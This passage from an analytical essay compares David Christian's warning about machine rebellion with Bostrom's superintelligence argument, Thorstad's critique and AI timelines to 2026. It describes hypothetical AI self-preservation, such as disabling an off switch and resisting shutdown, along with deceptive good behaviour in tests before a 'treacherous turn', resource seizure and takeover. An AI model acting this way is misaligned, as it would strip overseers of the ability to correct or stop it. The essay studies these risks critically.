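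2. High intelligence can serve almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this the orthogonality thesis, because he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of that skill and apply it to something people find pointless, so nobody should count on a very clever machine to work out that it ought to be kind.
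3. Most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and to stop people switching it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. More energy and computing power help with nearly any task, and a machine that is off can't do its task at all. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made a similar list, which included self-improvement and resistance to any change of goal.
4. People might be unable to stop a system that was far ahead of them. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls a large enough lead a "decisive strategic advantage". A machine that didn't have one yet might hide its plans until it did. He calls this the treacherous turn.

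This doesn't prove that a catastrophe will happen, but if the premises are true, the builders of a very capable machine could cause one unintentionally by giving it a goal that leaves out most of what people value.

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine with the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It first improves the factory, then improves itself, because a cleverer machine will find better ways to make paperclips. It also looks for more metal and power, which are plentiful in the Earth, in cities and in human bodies. In the passage Ough quotes, the machine converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

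The owners couldn't rely on the off switch because the machine would have a reason to disable it. Suppose the machine calculates that it will make a trillion paperclips if it keeps running and none if its owners turn it off, and that there is a 1 percent chance they will. Disabling the switch would then gain it ten billion paperclips on average, which would justify almost any effort. The machine could reach this conclusion without fearing death or having any feelings about its owners.

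Limiting the number of paperclips doesn't obviously help. Burden describes a machine that must make one million paperclips and then shut down safely. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, and each recount makes success slightly more probable. Since nothing else matters to its goal, it has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment.

Engineers could reward the machine for letting people shut it down, but Nate Soares and colleagues found a drawback at every level of reward they considered. The machine resists shutdown if the reward is too small and tries to make people press the shutdown button if it is too large. If the machine is exactly indifferent, it has a reason to take enormous gambles and force a shutdown whenever a gamble turns out badly.

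Christian's warning includes only part of this argument. In it, he raises the possibility of machines more intelligent than people and assumes that their rebellion could succeed. But he doesn't explain why their goals would conflict with ours, or why machines with very different goals would all end up seizing resources. The image of a revolt makes this omission easy to miss, because readers already understand why slaves might rise against their masters.

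### A danger without hostility

According to an essay from the IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technologies, Bostrom's machine would not fit the science-fiction stereotype of robots deliberately revolting against creators they now see as inferiors. It might look ruthless, but only because people had put obstacles in its way. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, likewise contrasts an evil robot overlord with a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips".

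On Bostrom's account, the danger doesn't come from resentment, so a polite and helpful machine might be just as dangerous as a resentful one. Its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety, because a machine preparing a treacherous turn would also behave well.

It also makes enslavement less likely. Butler's machines keep people as domestic animals because they need people to fuel and repair them. A machine that could overpower humanity could presumably build better workers, so it would have little use for slaves.

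Christian could have made the non-hostile version of the argument from his own chapter on bacteria. *E. coli* goes through his three steps without consciousness, and some strains can kill their host without any ill will. A superintelligence would go through the same steps with far better information. Its goal would come from its builders, perhaps by accident, rather than from natural selection, which favoured bacteria that survive and reproduce. It might protect itself only because staying switched on helped it achieve that goal.

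### Trends and an event without precedent

Christian and Bostrom also differ on how people can know about such a future. Christian wants any picture of the future to start from "powerful trends in the past", a principle that Freedenberg finds persuasive. Bostrom can't follow this principle very far, because no machine has ever surpassed people in nearly all domains, so he defines the kind of machine he means and works out what would follow if someone built it.

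*Superintelligence* opens with a section called "Growth modes and big history". In it Bostrom gives the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: about 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double about every two weeks. Bostrom rightly doesn't rest his case on this, since two jumps are too few to establish a pattern.

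A forecast based on trends can depend on which trends the forecaster chooses. Christian gives a lot of weight to growth that levels off as it meets planetary limits. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead extended the growth of technology and concluded that machines would transform human life in 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees had already placed Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". In figures that Burden reproduces, the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010. From around 2015 it doubled about every ten months, or more than four-thousandfold per decade. Anyone who extended that trend in 2022 would have expected AI to matter a great deal within the century. But trends in computing power cannot show what a machine would do once it had overtaken people.

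Christian could reply that his history of the universe is full of things that had no precedent, such as life, language and farming, which Big History treats as thresholds. One threshold is an uncomfortable parallel to AI, because after humans became much cleverer than other large animals, many of those animals went extinct, usually without anyone hating them. I think this is a good reply to the charge that a historian must expect more of the same, although it is little help in predicting dates.

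Bostrom's method has the opposite weakness, because experience can't correct a mistaken assumption about something that has never happened. Burden questions one such assumption, that a superintelligence would choose whatever action gets it the most of some quantity. People, the most generally intelligent species known, don't behave like that. They get angry, change their minds and lose interest, so a very intelligent machine might also be nothing like the paperclip maximiser.

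Bostrom's defenders can drop the assumption of a perfect maximiser and keep most of the argument. A machine only has to pursue its goals persistently enough that gaining resources and staying switched on would help it. Companies now train AI agents to keep working on long tasks despite obstacles, which makes the third premise plausible for such agents but doesn't show that they would go to the extremes of the paperclip example.

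Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) raises a different doubt, that "a lot has to go consistently and infallibly wrong" for the catastrophe to happen. If each of the four premises had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 6 percent. But the premises aren't independent, since a machine that greatly surpassed people would also be harder to stop. Even a 6 percent chance of losing the whole human future would be alarming.

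### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Good, Bostrom and others have not justified their expectation that self-improving machines would get smarter at an accelerating rate until they were far more intelligent than people.

Bostrom puts the issue in a simple formula:

rate of improvement = research effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

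Once a machine does most of the research on itself, the research effort rises with its intelligence. If the difficulty of improving it stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If the difficulty rises in proportion to its intelligence, the two effects cancel out and its intelligence grows linearly. If the difficulty rises faster, progress slows even though the machine keeps getting smarter.

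Thorstad thinks improvements become harder to make. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and by one estimate he cites, doubling the density of computer chips came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Enormous increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, for instance in chess. Some steps, such as building a chip factory, also take time however fast the designer thinks, and the slowest step limits the whole process. Thorstad uses the same kind of evidence as Christian, since he expects past patterns in research to continue.

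One reply is that chip density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. A company can copy an AI researcher far more cheaply than a university can train a human one, so research effort might grow faster than the problems get harder for some time. But Thorstad is disputing the claim that acceleration would last long enough to leave humanity far behind, and the copies would still need chips and electricity, which take time to supply.

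If Thorstad is right, his argument weakens Bostrom's fourth premise most. Slower progress would give people time to learn from weaker machines, and rival developers would probably stay close enough together that no single system gained a decisive lead. The argument would not affect the premises about goals. Christian's warning would also still hold, because he doesn't say that the machines would improve quickly, and the gradual handover that Butler described doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

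### Chapter 9 in 2026

The speed of AI development matters more to Christian's decision to discuss AI in the chapter on the middle future. If that placement was a forecast that AI would become important only after this century, it would have looked doubtful even in 2022. Ord's estimate, which Christian knew, covers the next hundred years, the same period as chapter 8. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had reported surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2040.

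Machines have also begun to help build their successors, as Good had in mind. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by about 1 percent. The saving was small, and people chose the problem.

By 2026, four years after Christian's book came out, controlling AI development had become an international political problem, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was calling for coordination even with authoritarian governments. In chapter 8, Christian says he treats nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as problems for the next hundred years because they require that kind of cooperation. By his criterion, AI now belongs with them, though that doesn't mean machines have escaped control.

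The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) would disagree with a timetable based on what AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organizations take that long to change how they work. They also warn that a model's score on a standard test is a poor guide to its usefulness, since a model can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job.

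On this view, the rest of the economy may change more slowly than an AI company does. An AI company can change how its researchers work in a few months, while a hospital or a court has to deal with liability, training and rules that exist for good reasons. The argument is less reassuring about loss of control, because a dangerous system inside a laboratory wouldn't depend on wider adoption, although it would still need access to money, machines or people outside.

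Their view also fits Christian's caution about trends that depend on human decisions, but it doesn't support a delay of a thousand years. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, largely because owners had to redesign the factories around them. A delay of that length would still put AI's main effects well within the century that chapter 8 covers.
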